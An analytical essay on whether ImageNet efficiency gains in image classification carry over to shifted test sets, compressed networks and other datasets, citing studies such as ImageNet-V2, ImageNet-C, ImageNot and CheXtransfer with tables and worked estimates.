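Models trained on much more data were the main exceptions in the tests by Taori and colleagues, though the effect was small at first. On ImageNet-V2, networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and Noisy Student reached 1.1. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was slightly below the line.

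CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images, showed much greater effective robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report that its accuracy falls by about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most networks trained on ImageNet. They examined five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive training objective, which pulls each image towards its own caption and away from others.

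"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolated the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting with CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

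They then did the reverse and removed most of the language from a more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using 1.7 million of them, which a simple program had labelled by searching the captions for class names. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the network without a language model was almost as robust.

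The other candidates explained little or none of CLIP's robustness. Over a hundred variations of the text prompts produced no gain beyond what mixing in random guesses would give. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already tested the effect of the number of images by training networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and these networks were less accurate but stayed on the line. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's more varied training images explain almost all of its robustness.

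Their experiments support this well at the accuracies they reached, but the key models scored below 50% on ImageNet, well short of the best CLIP models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats the exact cause as an open question. Language seems unlikely to be the main cause, because it added little when the images were the same, but variety could interact with scale in ways that small experiments miss.

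Even a very large gain of this kind would not count as an algorithmic efficiency gain, because G isolates the methods only if both learn from the same data. Training data alone can change accuracy substantially. *Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-50 on 1,281 generated images per ImageNet class. Improving the image generator raised accuracy on real ImageNet photographs from 8.4% to 34.2%, with the same classifier design, training procedure and training compute.

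OpenAI's efficiency record avoids this confusion because it includes only models trained on ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model is more vulnerable to it because it has a term for the number of training images but none for their variety. If someone fitted the model to accuracy on shifted images, they could mistake part of the benefit of web data for better algorithms, because the varied datasets arrived in later years.

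Fang and colleagues point out, however, that learning from captions removes the need for consistent class labels, which makes varied datasets much easier to assemble. A better method may therefore improve robustness indirectly, by making new data usable. This is real progress in machine learning, but a forecaster who counts it as algorithmic efficiency and then adds a separate allowance for better data would count it twice.

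### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use the shifted test sets, though often for purposes other than ranking networks by accuracy. For example, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet to test whether a system can detect its own confident mistakes.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with and without methods that adjust it to each unlabelled test image. The table includes TPS, the method with the best average accuracy on the four natural shifts. The last column gives results from 2018 to 2020 for networks trained only on ImageNet, so it shows rough magnitudes and is not a controlled comparison.

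| Test set | CLIP (%) | CLIP with TPS (%) | Trained on ImageNet alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 70.3 | 82.9 (PNASNet) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 72.2 (PNASNet) |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 | about 2 (DenseNet-121) |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 | 57.8 (AdvProp, an adversarially trained network) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 50.3 | 18.1 (AlexNet with random filters) |
| ImageNet-C, average | 25.5 | 27.4 | – |

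CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself, probably because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. On ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 53.9% for an ordinary network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scores 60.9%, so its effective robustness is 7 points. PNASNet is still more accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so a model with high effective robustness can still be the worse choice for ordinary photographs.

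ViT-B/16 dates from 2021 and is well behind the best image encoders of 2026, so web-trained models can now do at least this well. Web data helps more with some shifts than with others. CLIP loses an average of only 9.5 points on the four natural shifts but 41 points on digitally corrupted images, and TPS barely changes the loss on corrupted images.

TPS raises the average on the natural shifts from 57.2% to 63.0% without retraining CLIP, but it requires extra computation for every test image, which training compute does not include. If a newer method used such adjustments and an older one did not, G would include the newer method's whole improvement, even though part of the computation had only moved from training to use.

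## Efficiency gains recomputed on other test sets

A network's ImageNet score largely predicts its score on new images, so an efficiency gain can carry over in full even if every network loses accuracy.

### Why a common curve preserves the gain

Let T be the ImageNet validation set and T′ a new test set. Suppose that every network with accuracy a on T has accuracy g(a) on T′. The function g is strictly increasing and is the same for all networks, whether fully trained or not. A network then reaches a on ImageNet exactly when it reaches g(a) on the new images. The older method's training runs that meet one target are the same runs that meet the other, so the cheapest of them costs the same in both cases:

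C_old(T′, g(a)) = C_old(T, a)

The same reasoning applies to the newer method. Dividing one by the other gives

G(T′, g(a)) = G(T, a)

The proof assumes only that g is increasing and is the same for all networks. The curve may be straight or bent, and g(a) may be one point below a or forty. If every network scored half as well on some set of new images as on ImageNet, the full 44-fold gain would still hold on those images. A steep curve does not make the gain larger either. The slope of 1.11 that Recht and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2 is useful evidence about overfitting, but it does not by itself change G.

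The efficiency gain changes only if a network lies off the common curve. As with inflated scores, the size of the change depends on the slope of the learning curve. If the newer network lies d points below the common curve and improves by r points with each doubling of compute, the gain shrinks by a factor of 2^(d/r). If the older network lies below the curve instead, the gain grows.

### The matching target on ImageNet-V2

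The 44-fold measurement uses a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The matching target on ImageNet-V2 is 67.4%, which is AlexNet's score there when fully trained. AlexNet never reaches 79.1% on ImageNet-V2, so its compute for that target has no finite value and the gain is undefined.

Replacing AlexNet with a baseline that reaches 79.1% on the new images would not solve the problem. VGG-13 scores 79.5% on ImageNet-V2 but 89.2% on ImageNet, so a gain measured from it would describe progress at a much higher level of performance. That gain could differ from 44 even if every network lay exactly on the curve. ResNet-50 has no such replacement among the 67 models that Recht and colleagues tested, because its ImageNet accuracy is 92.9% and the best of them scores 90.4% on ImageNet-V2.

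### Near-ties on ImageNet

The full results of Recht and colleagues show how closely real networks follow the same curve. The table pairs networks with almost the same top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. The figures for GoogLeNet, MobileNet v1 and VGG-19 are for versions written in TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

| Network | Top-1, ImageNet (%) | Top-1, ImageNet-V2 (%) | Top-5, ImageNet (%) | Top-5, ImageNet-V2 (%) |
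|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 56.6 | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 57.2 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 71.0 | 57.4 | 90.0 | 79.4 |
| VGG-19 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 73.4 | 60.8 | 91.5 | 83.0 |
| BN-Inception | 73.5 | 62.1 | 91.6 | 83.4 |

SqueezeNet, a small network that its designers tuned to match AlexNet, is the only other neural network design tested whose accuracy is close to AlexNet's. Its top-1 lead over AlexNet is 1.7 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2, and its top-5 lead is 1.5 points on ImageNet and 1.6 on ImageNet-V2. So at the accuracy where Hernandez and Brown measured their gain, the two designs have the same relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy to within about half a point.

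MobileNet v1, a network for phones that once held the efficiency record, ties with VGG-19 at 71.0% on ImageNet but trails it by 1.2 points on ImageNet-V2. By top-5 accuracy, it falls six places in the ranking, more than any other model. In contrast, BN-Inception, a relative of GoogLeNet with batch normalization, increases its lead over VGG-16 from 0.1 points on ImageNet to 1.3 on ImageNet-V2.

Chance could explain part of these differences. The 95% confidence intervals on ImageNet-V2 overlap, at 56.4% to 58.4% for MobileNet and 57.7% to 59.6% for VGG-19. The overlap is only weak evidence of a tie, because both networks classify the same 10,000 images and their sampling errors are correlated. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% to 20% of the images, which would be typical judging by the models that Mania and colleagues compared, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4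 points and the gap would be close to three standard errors. However, the full results contain many near-ties, and some of those pairs will differ this much by chance.

The differences go in the same direction on an easier sample, limited to images that at least 70% of workers had accepted. On that sample, MobileNet trails VGG-19 by 1.3 points and BN-Inception leads VGG-16 by 1.1 points. This confirmation is only partly independent because both samples came from the same pool and may share images.

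Two other small networks, the mobile versions of PNASNet and NASNet, show the same pattern as MobileNet. They score 74.1% and 74.0% on ImageNet, nearly matching the 74.2% of VGG-19 with batch normalization. On ImageNet-V2 they score 60.9% and 60.8%, about a point below VGG-19's 61.9%. But another implementation of the mobile NASNet scores 61.6% on ImageNet-V2, so much of that network's shortfall may come from details of training. The pattern also appears in larger networks. The standard ResNet-50 beats DenseNet-169 by half a point on ImageNet but trails it by 0.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

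Networks built to save compute may therefore lose about a percentage point more accuracy than others on new photographs. The near-perfect linear fit that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNet-V2 does not rule this out, because their models' accuracies span such a wide range that individual networks can miss the line by a point without noticeably weakening the fit.

### What MobileNet's shortfall costs in compute

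Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model gives a rough estimate of how much compute corresponds to 1.2 points. In that model, top-1 accuracy is the product of a compute term σ(C) and a data term σ(D).

MobileNet would need 1.2 more points on ImageNet-V2 to match VGG-19. At a slope of 1.11, that corresponds to 1.2 / 1.11 = 1.08 points on ImageNet, so MobileNet would have to improve from 71.0% to 72.08%.

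For a network from 2017 trained on ImageNet alone, the data term follows from the fitted coefficients:

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × 5 = 1.878, so σ(D) = 0.8674

Dividing each accuracy by the data term gives the compute term it requires:

- At 71.0%, σ(C) = 0.7100 / 0.8674 = 0.8185, so C = 1.507
- At 72.08%, σ(C) = 0.7208 / 0.8674 = 0.8310, so C = 1.593

To make up MobileNet's deficit on the new images, C would have to rise by 0.086. Each unit of ln(compute) adds 0.154 to C, so ln(compute) would have to rise by 0.086 / 0.154 = 0.56. MobileNet would therefore need e^0.56, or about 1.75, times as much compute.

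This illustrates the scale and is not a measurement. The true deficit could be close to zero. Even if it is exactly 1.2 points, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.2, based on the interval for the compute coefficient alone, with the other coefficients held fixed.

If the same factor of 1.8 applied to EfficientNet-b0, the 44-fold gain would fall to about 25-fold, and the doubling time would rise from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to about 19. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the coefficient describes differences between finished networks, and at 71% accuracy each extra point already takes a lot of compute. EfficientNet-b0 was presumably improving much faster when it passed AlexNet's accuracy. If it was gaining five points per doubling of compute, making up a shortfall of 1.2 points would take only 1.2 times as much compute.

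### Measuring the 44-fold gain again

Hernandez and Brown counted training compute only until each network first matched AlexNet's accuracy, so the common curve has to hold for partly trained networks too. The ImageNet-V2 tables include only fully trained networks, and Miller and colleagues did their epoch-by-epoch check on CIFAR-10.

A simple, direct test would be to repeat the training runs, save each network's weights after every epoch, score them on ImageNet-V2 and count the epochs needed to reach AlexNet's 67.4%. If EfficientNet-b0 still needed four epochs and AlexNet still needed 90, the efficiency gain would again be 44-fold.

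The result would be noisy, mainly because AlexNet's top-5 accuracy on the validation images rose by only 0.3 points between epochs 62 and 90. A similar rise on ImageNet-V2 would amount to about 30 of the 10,000 images, so AlexNet could by chance already match its final score there at epoch 62. That would lower the measured gain to about 30-fold. A measured gain between 30-fold and 44-fold would thus be compatible with a gain that carries over in full.

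### Corrupted images separate the designs

Digital corruption is a more severe test of the common curve. Hendrycks and Dietterich report the mean corruption error and a relative version, which subtracts each network's errors on clean images to compare only the extra errors that corruption causes. AlexNet scores 100% on both measures, and lower is better.

They also list AlexNet's raw error rate for each type of corruption, from 56.5% for changed brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Multiplying these rates by the other networks' corruption errors gives those networks' raw error rates, from which we can calculate average accuracy on ImageNet-C. The last column of the table shows how far accuracy falls on the probit scale, where networks on a line with slope 1 all fall by the same amount.

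| Network | Clean top-1 (%) | Average top-1 on ImageNet-C (%) | Mean corruption error (%) | Relative corruption error (%) | Fall on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.97 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 17.9 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 1.13 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26.2 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 1.13 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 29.8 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 1.13 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 35.5 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 1.02 |
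| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33.1 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 0.99 |

AlexNet and the two ResNets lie almost exactly on one line, while SqueezeNet and the plain VGG networks lie clearly below it. If AlexNet and the ResNets also stay on that line during training, ResNet's efficiency gain over AlexNet is about the same on corrupted images as on clean ones.

SqueezeNet beats AlexNet on clean images, so its efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy can be calculated. On ImageNet-C it finishes 3.2 points behind AlexNet and misses the accuracy target, so the gain is undefined. Its worst results are on images with JPEG compression damage, where it makes 34% more errors than AlexNet, but it would trail even without them.

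The opposite happens between VGG-19 and ResNet-18. The fully trained ResNet-18 is less accurate than VGG-19 on clean images but 3.3 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Batch normalization seems to account for some of this, since it raises VGG-19's accuracy by 1.8 points on clean images, 2.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 5.7 on ImageNet-C. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain partly to batch normalization, so measuring on clean images understates at least this part of the progress.

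Several newer designs also do better under corruption than expected from their clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% versus 23.9%) but a lower mean corruption error (73.4% versus 76.7%). ResNeXt-50 improves on ResNet-50 by only one percentage point on clean images but lowers the mean corruption error to 68.2%. MSDNet, a network designed for efficient classification, has the same advantage, with a clean error of 24.6% and a mean corruption error of 73.6%.

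Small size seems to be the greater risk. CondenseNet, a DenseNet variant that saves computation by pruning connections, has a clean error of 26.3% and a mean corruption error of 80.8%. For a more heavily pruned version, these errors are 28.9% and 84.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that CondenseNet is slightly less robust than larger networks of similar accuracy, and that making networks smaller for mobile devices does not make them more robust. None of these results covers ShuffleNet or EfficientNet, which account for the last three records in the efficiency series. They are also small networks, but EfficientNet uses batch normalization and residual connections as well, so its robustness to corruption is hard to predict from the other designs.

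Networks stayed much closer to a common trend when the *objects* were unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined 25 broad types, such as bird and vehicle, and retrained the last layer of each network to recognise them, using only subtypes that are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then tested the networks on subtypes outside those classes. All the networks did noticeably worse on the new subtypes, but the different designs hardly deviated from the trend line.

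### Networks trained for speed

Entrants in the DawnBench contest tried to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet validation images as fast or as cheaply as possible. They could adjust their training until it just passed the target on those images, and these adjustments might have helped little on others.

*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) tested ImageNet models on 2,864 new Flickr pictures from 886 of the ImageNet classes. The standard ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained quickly on Google's specialised chips scored 92.6%. Four others, trained on small images first and larger ones later, scored 91.3% to 91.9%. AmoebaNet-D, a different design, scored 91.3%.

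With so few pictures, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so none of these gaps is large enough to establish a loss. The four lower-scoring ResNets are still the most relevant here because their method processes small images, which takes fewer operations and so saves training compute as G measures it. Some other entries only performed the operations faster. A loss of 0.9 points, the largest among the four, would be a third of the gap between the standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the same pictures.

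The test was also fairly easy. Coleman and colleagues took the five most relevant search results for each class and had a person check them, which probably favoured typical, easily recognised pictures. The standard ResNet-50 scores 7.5 points higher on them than on ImageNet-V2. A method that loses almost no accuracy on these pictures could still lose more on harder ones.

Their experiments also show that efficiency varies from run to run. When they repeated the contest's best entries, the time to reach the target varied by up to 12% around its average, and two of the entries that trained on progressively larger images missed the target in one or two of five runs. Most of the variation in related tests came from the number of epochs a network needed, which Hernandez and Brown also counted. A 10% difference between the gains on two test sets would therefore mean little unless researchers averaged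 over several runs.

### Compressed networks

Compression reduces the resources needed to run a trained network, for instance by deleting weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantisation). It does not reduce the compute used for training, so it leaves G unchanged. It is still a useful test of the common curve, because the compressed and original networks often have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy.

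In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored each weight of several networks in four bits. For DeiT-S, an image transformer, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.9% to 78.9%. On images with severely altered contrast, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%, and on three types of severe noise it fell by 3.9 to 4.3 points. If DeiT-S had moved along a line with slope 1 on the probit scale, it would have lost only about 1.2 points on the contrast images. These are the worst cases in the study, but they show that a network can fall below the curve even when its ImageNet accuracy drops only slightly.

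ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy in the same experiment, but this is weak evidence that its design is more robust. Its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, while DeiT-S's shrank from 84.2 to 26.2, so most of ResNet-50's weights evidently kept full precision.

A study using smaller images found a more favourable result. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) applied 15 combinations of pruning, quantisation and weight sharing to ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 69% of the compressed networks made no more errors than the originals.

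However, many of these networks received extra training during compression, and some also became more accurate on clean images. The most robust ResNet-50 improved from 88% to 92.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, a 39% reduction in errors, while its errors on corrupted images fell by about 23%. Its better score under corruption is therefore largely expected of a more accurate network and does not show that compression itself helps.

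The effect also depends on the kind of shift. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tested 16 quantisation methods on ten models that, like CLIP, match images with text. Quantisation often made the models more robust to synthetic noise but less accurate under natural shifts, measured with test sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They attribute both effects to the loss of fine detail inside the model, because coarse features survive noise well but are less useful for telling apart objects in unfamiliar styles. *Quantization Meets OOD* (2025) likewise reports that training a network with quantised weights can lower its accuracy on unfamiliar types of images.

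Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, can also help on some test sets and hurt on others. In *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025), networks trained this way on ImageNet's classes beat the original CLIP models on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch but did worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Part of the loss may come from specialising a model that had learned from varied web images, rather than from distillation itself. A mid-sized CLIP student did better on the shifted images when it learned from a larger CLIP model than when it learned from a still larger model trained on different data, even though the second teacher was more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

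## External validity when models are retrained on other data

Nearly all the networks that researchers tested on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and similar test sets were trained on ImageNet's own training images. Retraining on other data tests the methods' external validity, the degree to which a finding made on one dataset holds on datasets built differently. The two kinds of test can give different results. For example, a network trained only on ImageNet will classify chest X-rays badly, but its design may still be the best one to train on X-rays.

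ImageNet efficiency gains represent general algorithmic progress only if they hold when models are retrained on other data. A laboratory that trains a vision model in 2030 may well reuse batch normalization or residual connections, but these will save compute only if they also speed up learning on the laboratory's own data.

### ImageNot: a thousand unrelated classes

Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot to match ImageNet in scale but differ from it in most other respects. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, drawn from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. They began with every WordNet noun that appears in the captions and removed those that belong to ImageNet's classes. They then dropped nouns with too few images, as well as captions that mention more than one class. Finally, they used RoBERTa, a text-only language model, to compare each caption with the dictionary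 definition of its class, and kept the 1,000 classes with the closest matches. Much as in Shirali and Hardt's caption-based recreation of ImageNet, nobody checked the labels against the images. ImageNot and ImageNet images look different enough that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97% of the time.

The December 2025 revision compares nine designs, each in its most accurate version: AlexNet, VGG-19, MobileNet V3, DenseNet-161, Inception V3, ResNet-152, the transformer ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and EfficientNet V2-L. Salaudeen and Hardt trained all of them on ImageNot from random weights. This took some retuning because designs developed for ImageNet "do not readily train well on ImageNot", according to the paper's first version. Someone who knows the expected ranking could easily keep tuning a model until it reaches its expected rank. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt started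 from the published ImageNet settings, gave every model the same number of tuning runs, and widened the range of settings for all models only if one of them failed to train.

The nine networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Some of them are nearly tied on ImageNet, so the perfect match probably involved some luck. The sizes of the improvements also matched. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each network's accuracy by AlexNet's, the ratios on the two datasets fell on a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

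| Measure | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 0.57 | about 0.4 |
| EfficientNet V2-L's accuracy | 0.85 | about 0.6 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.49 | about 1.5 |
| Difference in percentage points | 28 | about 20 |
| Share of AlexNet's errors removed | 65% | about 33% |

Wrong labels could explain why progress on ImageNot looks much smaller in the last row. Suppose 30% of ImageNot's test labels were wrong in ways that no network could predict, and every network did as well on the remaining images as it does on ImageNet. AlexNet would score 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40 and EfficientNet V2-L 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.60, close to the real results. The ratio of their accuracies would be the same as on ImageNet, but the share of errors removed would fall from about two thirds to one third, because no network could avoid the errors caused by wrong labels. The true share of wrong labels is unknown,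 but the example shows why the ratio is the fairer comparison here.

The ImageNot results are strong evidence that the main designs of the 2010s were not fitted to ImageNet's particular classes or to the habits of its annotators. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of images, because ImageNot also consists of web pictures and has the same number of classes and nearly as many images.

### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

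Few people train a vision model from random weights on a small dataset. They usually take a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on the new images, which is called fine-tuning. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) applied 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% to 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and other subjects. The table gives the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the new datasets.

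| Training on the new dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet weights kept fixed, new final classifier | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights | 0.96 |
| From random weights, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| From random weights, 7 datasets with under 10,000 images | 0.29 |
| From random weights, 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |

The first two correlations reflect both the network's design and what it had already learned from ImageNet. Only the runs that started from random weights isolate the effect of the design. In those runs, designs that did better on ImageNet also did clearly better on the five larger datasets, which have roughly 20,000 to 76,000 training images, but the correlation was not statistically significant on the small ones.

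Fine-tuning also complicates compute comparisons. Kornblith and colleagues measured how long training took to reach 90% of a network's best odds of a correct answer on a dataset. Fine-tuning took 26 epochs on average and training from scratch took 444, a 17-fold difference in training steps. If the newer network in an efficiency comparison started from ImageNet weights and the older one from random weights, this difference would count in favor of the newer design unless the comparison included the compute used for ImageNet pretraining.

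### Five hundred designs of equal cost

Tuggener and colleagues reached their less encouraging result by sampling designs at random, whereas the other studies picked well-known networks. All 500 designs use the same type of building block and need 360 to 400 million operations per image, but they differ in depth (the number of blocks), width (the number of signals each block processes) and two finer settings. The researchers trained every design from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets, then calculated rank correlations between datasets. A rank correlation is 1 if the designs rank in the same order on both datasets, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

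| Dataset | Images | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet | With a version of ImageNet cut to a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 63,000 | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 10,000 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 43,000 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 40,000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
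| Natural scenes | 25,000 | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 8,000 | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The concrete dataset is uninformative because nearly every design solves it. On the power line and natural scene datasets, the designs that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse than average, so picking a design by its ImageNet score would be worse than picking at random.

The number of classes explains part of this. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet to two classes, the ranking of the designs became practically unrelated to the ranking on the full dataset. Comparing each dataset with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. A version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images in each resembled the small datasets much less than the ten-class version did, so the number of classes mattered more than the number of images.

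With a very basic training procedure, most designs misclassified 18% to 40% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5% to 6% for standard networks. Longer and better-suited training brought the best designs' error below 10% but left the relation to ImageNet performance almost unchanged.

The designs use about the same compute per image, so differences in accuracy between them reflect the design rather than the compute. This makes the experiment more relevant to efficiency than a ranking of networks of very different sizes. But all 500 designs contain residual connections, one of the advances to which Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain, so the experiment cannot show whether residual connections help on power lines. It does show that the best proportions for a network vary between datasets. The best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best for power lines,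 natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten. Hernandez and Brown also attribute part of the gain to better-proportioned networks, and that part looks the least likely to carry over without adjustment.

### Images collected for practical purposes

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues came from the web, often through the same search engines as ImageNet. They chose six datasets that experts had collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, with extensive tuning for each. The table covers only networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet. A slope of 0.1 means that a network ten percentage points more accurate on ImageNet tends to be one point more accurate on the new task.

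| Task | Training images | Classes | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

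If the less accurate networks are included, performance on all six tasks clearly rises with ImageNet accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came between AlexNet and the networks of the mid-2010s, and later gains on ImageNet improved performance little on four of the six tasks.

The trend on the satellite images may be flat because the networks had nearly reached the best possible score, since every network above 60% on ImageNet exceeds 98.5% there. The eye disease task still had room for improvement. A contestant's Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.927 on the competition's measure of agreement with clinicians, while the same design reached only 0.896 when Fang and colleagues trained it with additional data and image alterations. Better training could still raise scores substantially on this task after better designs had stopped helping.

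Chest X-rays give a similar result with far more data. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 designs on 224,316 X-rays to recognise conditions such as fluid around the lungs. Performance on the X-rays had essentially no relation to ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.08 for models trained from random weights and 0.06 for fine-tuned models.

ImageNet accuracy is weakly related to performance on ecology tasks. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, kept the weights of 46 trained networks fixed and fitted simple classifiers for nine tasks, such as identifying plankton. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average score. The rank correlation was 0.55 for all the networks and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, but the lower figure is too uncertain (0.15 to 0.65) to establish a decline. The networks also learned from different image collections,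 some of them biological, so the comparison is better evidence about trained models than about methods.

### Searched designs and training recipes

EfficientNet-b0, which holds the 44-fold efficiency record, was found by an automated search that selected designs partly for their accuracy on ImageNet. A search can try far more designs than a person can, so there is more chance that the chosen design benefits from peculiarities of that dataset. Ke and colleagues suspect that this happened. On X-rays, EfficientNet and MobileNet, both at least partly products of such searches, usually did worse than the older ResNet, DenseNet and Inception designs.

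That comparison disadvantages small networks, however. Ke and colleagues trained every network for three epochs, which is about 670,000 images, or half of one ImageNet epoch. EfficientNet-b0 needs roughly a tenth of ResNet-50's operations per image, so it could have trained on about ten times as many images with the same compute. Starting from ImageNet weights, the two networks tied at 0.859, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Matching ResNet-50's score with roughly a tenth of the operations per image is an efficiency gain, although a plot of scores alone doesn't show it. Starting from random weights, EfficientNet-b0 scored about 0.02 lower, and nobody measured how much longer it would have had to train to close that gap.

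Other results favour EfficientNet. *Beyond ImageNet* (Zhang, Ding and Liu, 2025) trained 11 small designs from scratch for 100 epochs on seven datasets, adjusting most of them to about 2.5 million weights. EfficientNet came first or second on all seven, which include dog breeds, indoor scenes and skin lesions, but it used about twice as many operations per image as MobileNet. The study used a ten-class subset of ImageNet in place of the full dataset. Calculated from the published accuracies, the rank correlation between this subset and the other datasets is 0.56 to 0.68 for five of them and only 0.2 for skin lesions. On ImageNot, a later and much larger EfficientNet came first.

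If architecture search did fit EfficientNet to ImageNet, the estimated rate of progress would change only modestly, because the doubling time is almost the same without EfficientNet.

A design can also depend on a training procedure developed for ImageNet. In *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024) trained seven well-known designs with the same settings on eight unusual datasets, including chess positions, music spectrograms and words encoded as grids of pixels. AlexNet beat ConvNeXt on all eight. On a task that requires adding three handwritten digits, AlexNet scored 94.9% and ConvNeXt 38.1%. On ImageNot, where each design had its own settings, ConvNeXt came second and AlexNet last. Geada and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might help ConvNeXt, and its 38% score on such a simple task suggests that it had barely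 trained. They also tested programs that searched for a new design for each dataset, and these beat all seven standard designs on seven of the eight datasets. The search methods therefore carried over better than some of the designs people had chosen using ImageNet.

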